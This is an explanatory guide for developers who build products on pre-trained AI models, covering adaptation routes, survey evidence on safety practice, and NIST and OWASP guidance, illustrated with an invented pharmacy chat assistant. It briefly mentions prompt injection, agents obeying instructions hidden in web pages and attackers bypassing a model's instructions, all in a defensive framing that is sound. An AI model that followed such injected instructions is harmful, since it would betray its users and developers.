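# Safety Guidelines for Developers Who Build on Pre-trained AI Models

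## Who builds on pre-trained models, and what they take over

A pre-trained model is an AI model that one organisation has trained on a large body of general data and that others can reuse or adapt. A pre-trained model broad enough to serve many different products is called a foundation model. The organisation that trained and released the model is the upstream developer, and a person or team that builds a product on it is a downstream developer. Downstream developers are responsible for choosing a model, adapting it, testing the result and monitoring it in use. Safety guidelines for them cover how to do this work so that the product does not harm its users or anyone else.

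Cost explains much of this division of labour. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite an estimate that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They add that upstream developers lack the capacity and knowledge to adapt their models to every sector. Other organisations do this work, and their number is growing quickly. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models went from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

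A hypothetical example of a smaller firm is one with six employees that builds a chat assistant for a pharmacy chain. Customers send the assistant 20,000 messages a day about opening hours, orders and medicines. It runs on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which nobody at the firm helped train. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. "Open-weight" means that the upstream developer has published them for download.

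### Four ways of building on a model

The simplest route is to write instructions for a hosted model, which runs on the machines of the upstream developer or a cloud company. Each time a user writes, the product sends the model the team's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The product then displays the text the model returns, perhaps after a filter has checked it. The instructions might limit an assistant to pharmacy matters and have it refer questions about dosage to a pharmacist. They affect the model's output without changing its weights. A team that runs its own copy of an open-weight model writes instructions in the same way.

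Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with documents to use in its answers. The team splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search step adds the best-matching passages to the request, and the model composes its answer from those. The invented firm does this with the patient leaflets for the medicines the chain sells, since the model's training data may hold an old version of a leaflet or none.

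Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The team collects example questions with the answers it wants, then trains the model further, adjusting its weights until its output is closer to the examples. The invented firm uses the chain's old customer-service chats. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, where the customer uploads examples and never handles the weights.

A team can also connect the model to other software to turn it into an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with limited human oversight. The request then lists the available tools, such as a search of the chain's order system. The model's output names a tool and the details to pass to it. The product's code runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then calls another tool or answers the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because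 people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

Developers can combine these routes, as the invented firm does with instructions, retrieval, fine-tuning and one tool. Each gives the team control over something but leaves something else it can't see.

| Route | What the team controls | What the team cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a hosted model | The wording, the choice of model, the filters around it, who gets access | The weights, the training data, changes that the host makes to the model |
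| Retrieval | The documents, the search, who may see which document | Whether a given answer came from the documents or from the model's training |
| Fine-tuning | The examples, the length of training, which version to ship | What the original training contained; which older behaviour the new training has disturbed, until someone tests for it |
| Tools | Which tools exist, what each may read or change, which steps need a person's approval | Which sequence of calls the model will produce in a situation nobody has tried |

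Whether the model is hosted or downloaded matters as much as the route. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that third parties may update a hosted model without notice, so a team cannot assume its customers are using the configuration it tested. A team with downloaded weights can keep the tested version for as long as it likes. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* explains that the host of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and act on abuse. If the invented firm runs the model on its own servers, it must do all the monitoring itself.

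The best evidence on how teams build comes from a study of agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models without any fine-tuning, and 17 used closed models. Teams said that fine-tuning takes effort and that they must repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. A newer model can also break a product that relies on prompts, and some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and towards the Americas, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, the typical team in it wrote instructions around a model that it could not inspect. The invented firm, which fine-tunes a model with open weights, is in the minority on both counts.

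### Who counts as a downstream developer

There is no generally accepted definition of a downstream developer. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they handle safety. They counted anyone who helps put a component derived from a pre-trained model into software they ship. Williams and colleagues, who ask whom the law should regulate, count only those who modify a foundation model, not those who use one unchanged.

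The two definitions are closer than they look, because Williams and colleagues take "modify" broadly. Their examples include prompting, tool use and scaffolding, which means programs that structure a model's reasoning or pass information between several copies of it. A team can therefore qualify without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues would also count programmers who add an unaltered translation model to a web shop's product pages, but Williams and colleagues would not. The wider definition seems better for safety work, because the shop chose the model and how to use it, and a mistranslated allergy warning hurts a customer just as much if nobody modified the model.

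### The five stages of the work

Gao and colleagues organised their interviews around a nine-step development lifecycle that other researchers based on the experience of teams at Microsoft. Several of the steps concern training a model from scratch. Five stages are enough to describe the work of a team that reuses a model.

During requirements and model selection, the team writes down what the product must do and must never do, and picks a model. Next comes data preparation, in which the fictional firm gathers leaflets for retrieval and removes names from old chats before training on them. During adaptation, the team writes the instructions, fine-tunes the model and connects tools. In evaluation, it tests the whole product, including the filters and documents. The last stage, deployment and monitoring, continues for as long as customers use the product.

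Real projects do not go through these stages in order. Many skip fine-tuning. Teams return to evaluation when there is a new model version, and they may return to the data after a customer complains.

### Safety, security and ethics

Gao and colleagues define safety as avoiding harm from accidents or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to protection against unintentional harm and assigns intentional harm to security. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by scope, with safety covering the whole system, including its people and foreseeable misuse, and security enforcing the boundaries set by a policy, often around a single component.

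The distinction by scope is more useful to a product team. *The Conscience Fallacy* states that "a security mechanism contributes to safety without establishing it". Suppose the invented firm sets up the order system so that customers can open only their own records. This security measure is necessary, but it doesn't protect a customer who logs in properly and then receives wrong advice about a dose.

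AI ethics includes safety, along with fairness, accountability, transparency and general human well-being. These categories can overlap. Gao and colleagues place fairness under ethics, but they also list biased output among the safety concerns that developers raised. However a team classifies bias, a biased answer that can injure someone or deny them care belongs on its list of things to test.

### Why a safe model does not make a safe product

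Engineers in older industries judge a product's safety in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

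Carmakers have a procedure for assessing a part separately from its use, but the three researchers report from experience that it is hard to carry out. Engineers have to analyse each possible arrangement of an electric motor, which might sit at every wheel or only on the rear axle. A language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so its upstream developer cannot analyse them all.

Whether an answer is safe can depend on who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time questions about health and money. Another model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular person, using a profile written by health and finance professionals. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding up to five personal facts to the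 questions, as users might do themselves, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The size of the drop should be given little weight, since human experts did not validate the scoring at scale and a model told that a user is vulnerable will tend to give lower scores. But it is believable that answers are less safe for vulnerable users, and a test that assumes an average user will miss harm to the others.

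Misuse raises a related problem. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that the text of a phishing email is like that of any other email. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the use. They consider the argument weaker for accidents and say it does not cover reliance on flawed medical advice, where studying models makes sense. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The two positions are close. For a pharmacy assistant, a more accurate model is a safer starting point, but the firm must still test what it builds.

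The upstream developer knows what went into the model's training and which behaviour it tried to suppress, but does not know the product's users, documents, tools or purpose. The downstream developer knows the product but little about the training. As a result, according to Williams and colleagues, a team may weaken a model's safeguards without realising it, and the upstream developer cannot predict every modification that others will make.

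Published documentation fills only part of the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though changes to many of the criteria may account for some of the fall. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a downstream team cannot tell how much of a good score comes from test material that was already in the training data. Companies that release their model weights can also disclose little about their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

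### How the invented assistant could hurt someone

A customer asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant says yes, which is right for most adults. But she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and combining the two can cause serious bleeding. She did not mention the warfarin, and the assistant did not ask. The answer might well pass an upstream test of general medical knowledge.

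A man types in his former partner's name and date of birth and asks what she has on order. The tool returns her prescriptions, and the assistant lists them. No improvement to the model would have prevented this, because the firm's code accepts a name and date of birth as proof of identity.

For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on chats about deliveries and refunds. When a user writes that he has swallowed a whole packet of paracetamol, the assistant might politely summarize the leaflet's dosing instructions when it should send him to emergency care at once.

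Such failures can be very rare per message and still happen often in a product that handles many messages. The failure rate is the share of interactions in which a product breaks a stated safety requirement. If the invented assistant fails on one message in 10,000 and receives 20,000 messages a day, it fails about twice a day, or about 730 times a year. A colleague who tried 200 typical messages before the launch would have a 98% chance of seeing no failures.

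## How teams handle safety now, and why practice varies

Downstream teams know about most of the ways their products can cause harm, but what they do about it varies widely. This is the main finding of Gao and colleagues, who attribute much of the variation to a lack of concrete guidance. Later studies also found that practice is uneven. Gao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and some of their own figures suggest other causes.

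### Interviews, a survey and a record of incidents

The third version of the study combines 16 interviews, 86 survey responses and 874 incident records. To find interviewees, the researchers wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a public platform where people share AI models. Few agreed to talk, and five of the 16 came from the researchers' own professional network. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the work on a product, from choosing a model to maintenance. At each stage, the interviewer asked what worried the developer, then what the developer did about it. The interviewers did not define "AI safety" and stepped in only when someone strayed to subjects such as carbon emissions.

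The researchers turned the answers into 43 survey statements and recruited 128 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 27 for lack of experience and another 15 after reading their descriptions of recent projects. About half of the remaining 86 had worked on five or fewer AI products, and 47% had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern AI models. Participants rated the importance of each safety concern and their agreement with statements about obstacles on five-point scales. For each practice, they said whether they never did it, did it only when necessary, did it regularly or treated it as a priority.

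To compare these opinions with actual harm, two of the researchers categorized every record in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems. The categories were the concerns the interviewees had raised, and a record could fall under several.

### Developers worry most about data, which few incident reports mention

| Concern | Developers who rate it very or extremely important | Average importance (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
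|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the fine-tuning data | 97% | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches by the model | 87% | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the original training data | 96% | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 84% | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 87% | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 4.24 | 32.4% |
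| Unintended use or over-reliance | 81% | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The four data and privacy concerns rank at or near the top of the survey for importance but account for the fewest incidents. Unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a product's answers, has the lowest average importance but appears in almost a third of incidents. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to unintended use.

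The survey evidence in that comparison is weak. Only 0.35 points separate the highest average from the lowest, and which concern ranks last depends on the measure. Harmful output ranks last by the share of developers who rate a concern very or extremely important. Respondents could also rate every concern as important without making trade-offs. They might order the eight concerns differently if they had to divide ten days of work among them.

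The incident half has a different problem, which is that people outside a company can report only what they saw, so a fault in the fine-tuning data is usually recorded as a bad answer. If the invented firm had fine-tuned its assistant on old chats in which shop staff gave wrong advice about doses, a reporter would write about the wrong dose and probably never hear of the chats. The 7.6% for fine-tuning data is therefore likely to be too low, and developers may be right to worry about data as much as they do.

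The database also covers every kind of AI. The researchers' typical example of a reliability failure is driving software that runs a red light or misidentifies an object, which is of very little use to a team with a chat assistant. The 50.3% figure is not a failure rate, since nobody knows how many uses of AI went well. The researchers draw no direct link between the people they interviewed and the systems in the database.

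Even so, 270 records of unintended use or over-reliance are hard to dismiss. In 15.1% of all incidents, this problem occurred together with a reliability failure, meaning somebody trusted an unreliable system with a job it could not do. Companies have laid off staff based on an AI system's output, with no human check. One interviewee described medical use of software that was not certified for it. Teams can easily miss this kind of harm because they look for faults in the product, which may be working as its developers intended. The invented assistant could answer every question about opening hours correctly and still be dangerous if customers began to use it in place of a pharmacist.

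### The same practice on paper can mean very different work

In the survey, developers reported ensuring the quality of their datasets most often, with an average of 3.25 out of 4, followed by security practices at 3.24. Documentation scored 2.93. Collecting users' feedback about safety came last at 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

A score of 3 means doing something regularly, so even the lowest score describes a fairly diligent group. The interviews are less reassuring. One developer tested a model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers looked safe. Another scored the model's outputs automatically for privacy problems and passed the low-scoring ones to a person. A third, whose speech recognition product was for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents and then retrained the model on them.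 All three could truthfully report in a survey that they work on safety regularly, because the scale measures how often people do something, while most of the variation is in how well they do it.

Data protection varies just as much. One interviewee's company policy requires encrypting datasets before transferring them. Another interviewee works in a small team that has verbally agreed to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office, but nobody formally enforces this. Gao and colleagues use this contrast to argue that smaller companies have fewer rules, and they describe the first interviewee as working for a large company. However, their table of participants lists both people under small organisations, so either the text or the table is wrong. If the table is right, the example still shows how far practice varies, but it doesn't support the claim about company size.

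Teams also address some dangers more thoroughly than others. Testing scored 3.22 for the model's behaviour and 2.94 for misuse, and the share of people who gave it a low priority was 16% for behaviour and 27% for misuse. This difference is better evidence of neglect than the importance ratings, because it is based on what the same people say they do.

The study's best-known criticism, that developers do too little before they choose a model, rests on the interviews alone. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded all early-stage practices. An earlier version of the study reported that, of 18 interviewees, five looked into a model's background, three examined the content of datasets, and three considered who the users would be and what was sensitive for them. The interviewers did ask about model selection, so the few mentions are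 some evidence that these checks were uncommon among interviewees. But nobody knows how common they were among the 86 survey respondents.

### Other studies find informal testing and tight limits on products

There are still few studies of this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) notes that most research up to August 2025 did not focus on generative AI. The few studies of product teams since then have found, as Gao and colleagues did, that testing is often informal, but they are less critical of it.

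For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models, mostly hosted ones. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging the answers by feel. One of them scored a creative writing assistant's output in a huge spreadsheet, but still based each score on whether a line sounded like a real person. Another participant used a method from safety engineering. He listed what must not happen, derived requirements from the list and tied each test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. Most participants' methods fell between these two, and 11 people were trying to turn their improvised tests into something reusable. Only six documented and shared their methods, which fits the low score for documentation in the earlier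 survey.

The two studies seem to disagree about user feedback, since 17 of the 19 in the interview study collected it. This is probably because Gao's survey covered feedback on safety, while the interview study counted feedback of any kind, including star ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. A participant who worked on a legal research product found such ratings of little use because they don't show which of several specific ways an answer went wrong. A team can also collect plenty of feedback and still learn almost nothing about safety, since a customer of the invented pharmacy might give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer that contains the wrong dose.

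Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. Their best example is a chatbot that seemed fine to its developers until a younger Black woman tried it and found it patronising. The team had no metric for that and could hardly have written one in advance. The argument is convincing for discovering what to measure, but much weaker for catching rare failures, which a few hundred trial messages will usually miss however good the tester's judgement is.

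Agent builders rely on human judgement too. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, the team had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. Of the 31 people who answered the evaluation question in their wider survey, 74% had people check the output and 52% had another model judge it, often using both methods. With so few answers, these percentages are rough. Some teams combined the methods by having a model score each response and experts review the low-scoring ones, along with a random sample of the rest. Another team used no automated checks and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

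These teams put much of their effort into limiting what the agent could do. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One company gave its agent read-only access, so it could write a bug report but not change the live system. Others made agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, until their changes had passed a check. Counting only tests would miss this work, which may prevent more harm than another round of testing. However, 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, which even a read-only agent can show to the wrong person. The interviewees said they were putting correctness ahead of security for now.

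Almost all of this evidence comes from what developers told researchers. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) instead examined the test files in the code repositories of AI agents. Most were conventional software tests, which confirm that a function still returns the right value after a change. Tests for problems specific to agents, such as overstepping permissions or obeying instructions hidden in a web page, were much less systematic. Some projects did have them. One coding tool, for instance, has tests to ensure that it rejects file names crafted to reach outside the permitted folder. Teams may run other safety tests outside their repositories, but the result matches what the interviewees said about their own practices.

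Public documentation for finished products is also thin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no documented guardrails, the controls around a model that block or change unsafe content, for nine. These figures measure disclosure and are only weak evidence of practice, because a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. They also include agents from companies that train their own models.

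### Developers name many obstacles and rank them closely

Respondents to the survey by Gao and colleagues agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff were obstacles, rating each 4.26 out of 5 on average. Gaps in technical knowledge came next at 4.21. Seventy-nine per cent agreed that unclear safety policy is a problem. One interviewee faced a rule against "untrusted" software libraries and had to work out alone which ones it covered.

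A newer survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), confirms the complaint about documentation. It covered 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with such models. Among the reusers, 42% listed models that perform worse than advertised as one of their three main concerns, and 32% listed incomplete or unclear documentation. Only 22% of the publishers said that they fully document more than four-fifths of the models they release. Reusers cope by searching other sites, asking in forums, running small experiments or switching to another model. These workarounds take time and skill, which puts small teams at a disadvantage.

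For some problems, better documentation would not be enough because nobody has a good fix. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 posts about security in the discussion pages of AI projects, then read a sample of 753. They identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Unsafe loading of model files, which can let hidden code run on the user's computer, was among the most common problems. Developers can avoid much of this risk by using a safer file format, as one of Gao's interviewees did. Solutions were scarce and often indirect for problems inside the model or its data, such as malicious output or leaks of sensitive information. The study covers only security, but a model that gives dangerous medical advice is unlikely to be easier to fix.

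Even a team that tests its product may not know what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, and 17 had this trouble. One asked what her company would do if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness, the degree to which answers rest on the supplied documents. The best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, no one answered. The difficulty is partly technical, because a low score could come from the instructions, the document search, the model or a combination of them. But it also reflects poor planning, because nobody had decided in advance what score was too low.

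### Whether missing guidance causes the variation

A lack of guidance could lead to uneven practice. Suppose the six-person firm's contract with the pharmacy chain calls for a "safe and responsible" assistant. Somebody at the firm must decide which answers are unsafe, how many test questions to ask, how many failures to accept and who can stop the release. An engineer who used to work at a bank might begin by masking customers' names in the old chats. A colleague with a background in web design might try the assistant for an afternoon and look for rude replies. Both could say they had honoured the contract. Their choice affects later work, since a team that never considered customers on blood thinners will not write test questions about them or watch for them after release. A second firm with the same model, budget and contract could end up with a very different level of safety.

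Some of the evidence fits this account. A participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues looked for ways to evaluate a product and found frameworks that were "all academic and none of them have been tested in product". The team built its own method without knowing whether it was sound. Guidance existed, but the team could not use it, so the shortage may be of usable guidance. The interviewee who encrypts datasets also fits, because a specific rule led directly to a specific action. However, that rule was compulsory, so the example does not show whether the same instruction would have worked as advice.

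Gao and colleagues did not design their study to settle the question. They did not compare teams with and without guidelines, or follow a team before and after it adopted some. All their information about practice comes from the developers' own accounts. Developers who have done little testing also have a reason to blame unclear policy, since that is more comfortable than citing a lack of interest.

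Unclear policy scored 4.01, ninth among the 11 obstacles in the survey. The gaps between scores are small, and respondents agreed with nearly every item, so ninth place does not mean policy is unimportant. But the ranking cannot support the view that policy matters most. The researchers stress that policy problems came up at every stage of development, but their chart of the stages shows that shortages of time and money did too.

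Lack of time looks like a strong rival explanation. When Ajibode and colleagues asked model publishers what kept them from documenting their models fully, 64% said time pressure always or often did, while 28% said the same of having no clear standard for what to include. These percentages are based on about 39 answers, and documenting a model is not the same task as making a product safe. Still, this is one of the few times researchers have compared the two causes.

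But money and staff cannot fully explain why practice varies. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc. Few companies have more money or AI specialists than Microsoft, so if resources were enough to make practice consistent, its teams should have varied less.

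Expertise and priorities also differ between teams. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 35 IBM developers of agent products analyzed a risk that their team had tried to reduce. They listed its causes and consequences, and controls to prevent it or limit the damage. Product developers can evidently do this kind of analysis, but the researchers had picked people with experience of addressing risks. In other companies, the analysis may not change what teams do. One participant in *Results-Actionability Gap* described colleagues who heard about a problem late in development and, although they had all the information they needed, decided to release the product and deal with the problem afterwards.

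Some variation comes from differences between products. Pan and colleagues point out that a coding agent's work is easy to check because the program either passes its tests or fails them. With an agent that handles insurance approvals, mistakes may not show until a patient's treatment is late or the company loses money. One team in a regulated field needed months to collect and label test data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that practice also varies by type of company. Consumer agents tend to come with guardrails, while platforms for building agents leave that work to their customers. Suppliers of business software treat safety mainly as compliance and data security. This pattern suggests that companies are responding to what their customers and regulators ask for, rather than varying at random, and some of the resulting differences are sensible.

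A fair test would give half of a group of similar teams a guideline that states who must do what and when, then have outsiders score the products without knowing which teams had it. Gao and colleagues propose an evolving checklist and tiered certification, and either could be tested this way. Until someone runs such a trial, the most reasonable view is that missing guidance is one cause among several and that its importance depends on the task. Guidance probably matters most where the right action is easy once a team knows about it, such as encrypting a dataset, choosing a safe file format or writing down what score would stop a release. The invented firm could do all three within a week. Guidance would help it less with questions about drug interactions, because none of its six employees is a pharmacist and someone would have to pay for one.

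## Finding safety guidance and judging whether it can be acted on

Government agencies, security specialists and non-profit organisations publish safety guidance for AI products, much of it free, so a team does not have to invent its own rules. The hard part is turning this guidance into a task that a particular person does at a particular time, and some documents help with that much more than others.

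### Where to look and what each document is good for

The most general document is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The current version, 1.0, dates from 26 January 2023, and its use is voluntary. It has four parts: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (working out the setting and its risks), measure (assessing the risks) and manage (acting on them). A team can use the framework to check whether it has overlooked a whole area, such as deciding who may stop a release. The framework helps less with the daily work of building a product.

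A companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), is more useful to a team with a chat assistant. It sets out the risks of generative AI and suggests actions against them. NIST released it on 26 July 2024. Each action has a code that links it to the main framework. For example, MS-2.10-001 belongs under "measure". The profile works best as a source of tasks that a team might otherwise forget. A downstream team can skip the actions that make sense only for an organisation that trains its own models.

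NIST is revising the main framework. According to a notice in the online edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A team that relies on the framework should keep a copy of the version it used. After the revision, a pharmacy assistant must still avoid false statements about medicines, which are dangerous whether or not the framework mentions misinformation.

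NIST has also renamed the heading for this work. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, now uses that title for AI in general, not for machines cleverer than people. The page still lists the framework under its old name, but a search for "AI" may miss newer documents. One example is the draft "SI Report" (NIST, 2026), published in November 2026, which classifies attacks on AI agents and defences against them. NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December. The draft is meant to establish a common vocabulary, so a small team can wait for the final version.

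OWASP, a community that writes free guidance on software security, addresses developers more directly. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August 2026. The guide explains each risk for large language model (LLM) applications, describes how an attack might happen and recommends ways to prevent it. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three are prompt injection (input that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions), sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (a product having more power to act than its job requires).

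The ranking draws on both expert opinion and thousands of incidents, which do not always match. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection ranks first although few recorded incidents involve it. Expert opinion and incidents match closely on sensitive information disclosure. The list is a good guide to known security problems, but it does not cover every way an assistant can hurt someone.

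OWASP has a separate top ten for agent applications. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced that it had received a donation of the Agent Control Standard, which concerns controls that work while an agent is running. Both become important once a product can do things that are hard to undo, so an assistant that can cancel a prescription needs them more than one that only looks up orders.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency lists an application's risks and then tests the whole product against them. The method was tried on two public-facing chatbots before release. The paper is useful because it explains how an organisation can choose which risks to test for. It is a workshop paper about one agency's experience, separate from the official testing guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

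The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, wrote *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for upstream developers. The reader selects a type of model and a type of release, and the website returns a set of practices. The web page is undated, but its examples of chatbots include Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. A downstream team can use the guidance to see what it may reasonably expect from a model's publisher. This may be less than the team hopes for, because describing intended uses, limitations and safe development practices to downstream developers is a recommendation beyond the minimum for narrow-purpose open models. The Partnership's guidance on the open foundation model value chain is closer to a downstream team's own work, because it also covers people who adapt open models or build applications on them.

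Gao and colleagues mention a newer document, UL 3115, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2026. It is an outline for evaluating the safety of AI products, including purely digital ones such as customer-service applications. It covers subjects including robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and companies are supposed to use it alongside the standards for their own type of product.

### A four-part test

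A team can carry out an actionable guideline without first having to decide what it means. The following test is this reference's own and has no official standing. A guideline passes if a reader can answer four questions from its text:

1. Who acts?
2. At which stage of the work?
3. What do they do?
4. What result counts as done?

One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues had no help interpreting a rule against "untrusted" third-party libraries, which are ready-made code from outside the company.

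The rule fails on all four questions. A reader cannot tell who judges a library, or whether that person does so once or before every release. An auditor would have no result to show that the team had complied. Nobody can follow the instruction "Do not use" without knowing what makes a library trustworthy. One programmer might trust any library with a million downloads, while a colleague might trust only those from large companies. Another interviewee described people similarly choosing models by reputation: "A lot of people seem to go with Meta."

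A version that passes could read as follows:

> Before adding or updating a library in the product, the developer looks for that exact version on the approved list. If it is missing, the technical lead checks that it comes from the project's official page, that its maintainers have been active in the past year, and that it has no known serious vulnerability without a fix. The lead then approves or refuses it and records the decision with a name and date. The task is done when the automated build rejects every library version that is not on the list.

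The details are only examples. A company might accept an older library that needs no more changes, as long as the lead writes down why. It should also decide whether the rule covers downloaded models, since their files can also contain hidden code.

The test shows only whether people can follow a rule and whether others can check that they did. Judging whether the rule is worth following takes some knowledge of the danger. A rule that the office manager must print the model's documentation before each release would pass the test but protect nobody. Attackers can also tamper with a library after the lead has approved it, even if it met every condition at the time.

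Official guidance often cannot be acted on either. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, reproduces action GV-1.2-001 from the NIST profile. The action calls for policies and processes to document the origin and history of training data and generated data, while "balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". It does not specify who should write the policies, when they should do it, or how much documentation is enough. A downstream team also usually cannot find out where the original training data came from.

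The invented firm could still use part of this action. Before fine-tuning, the engineer who prepares the old customer chats could record each file's source, the dates it covers and who gave permission to use it. The work would be done when every file in the training folder had an entry. This takes an afternoon and would help the firm trace a bad answer back to its source.

### Keeping customers' personal data out of answers

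The differences between the documents are easier to see in a single task. Suppose the invented firm wants to make sure its assistant never reveals one customer's personal data to another.

The NIST profile's broad description of the danger, which the National Law Review quotes, includes leaks of health and location data as well as "de-anonymization", which means working out whom supposedly anonymous data describes. For example, if only one person in a village takes a certain rare medicine, a pharmacy chat that mentions the medicine and the village can identify that person without a name.

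The corresponding action, reprinted from the profile in myctrl.tools' *MS-2.10-001*, is to red-team the system (deliberately try to make it fail) to find out whether it reveals personal information or repeats samples of its training data.

In the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends a longer set of measures, including masking sensitive content before training and giving each user or process access only to the data it needs. A team can also instruct the model not to reveal certain kinds of data, but OWASP warns that the model may not comply and that attackers can bypass such instructions. Google gives Android developers similar advice in *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*. The guide mainly stresses cleaning data before it reaches the model, and also recommends regularly trying to make the app leak data.

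| Source | What to do about personal data | Who acts | Stage | What counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile, reprinted by myctrl.tools | Try to make the system reveal personal information or training data | Not named in the action | Evaluation, by implication | Not stated |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Mask data before training; restrict access; filter inputs; explain to users what not to enter | "Application owners" for the terms of use; otherwise unnamed | Before training, for masking; mostly open for the rest | Not stated |
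| Goh and colleagues | Add the risk to the team's own list, write test questions about it and count the safe answers | Development team, after consulting legal, product and compliance staff | Before release and periodically afterwards | A level that the organisation sets for itself |
| Partnership on AI | Evaluate the risks of the particular use | Application developer | Not stated for application developers | Not stated |
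| Android Developers | Clean data before it reaches the model; try to make the app leak | Developer of the app | Development, then regularly | Not stated |

None of the five specifies a result that would show the firm it had finished. Goh and colleagues come closest, because they tell each organisation to set a level. But their list would not have led the firm to this problem, because its three main categories are undesirable content, specialised advice and political content, the main concerns of a government agency. The firm would have to add personal data itself, as the method allows.

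The documents also differ in which failures they would prevent. In the earlier example of a man who obtains his former partner's prescriptions, the data comes from the live order system, not from training, so masking the old chats would make no difference. Red-teaming would expose the fault only if a tester thought of posing as another customer. Following the OWASP advice on access would fix the cause, because the tool could no longer fetch records the user has no right to see.

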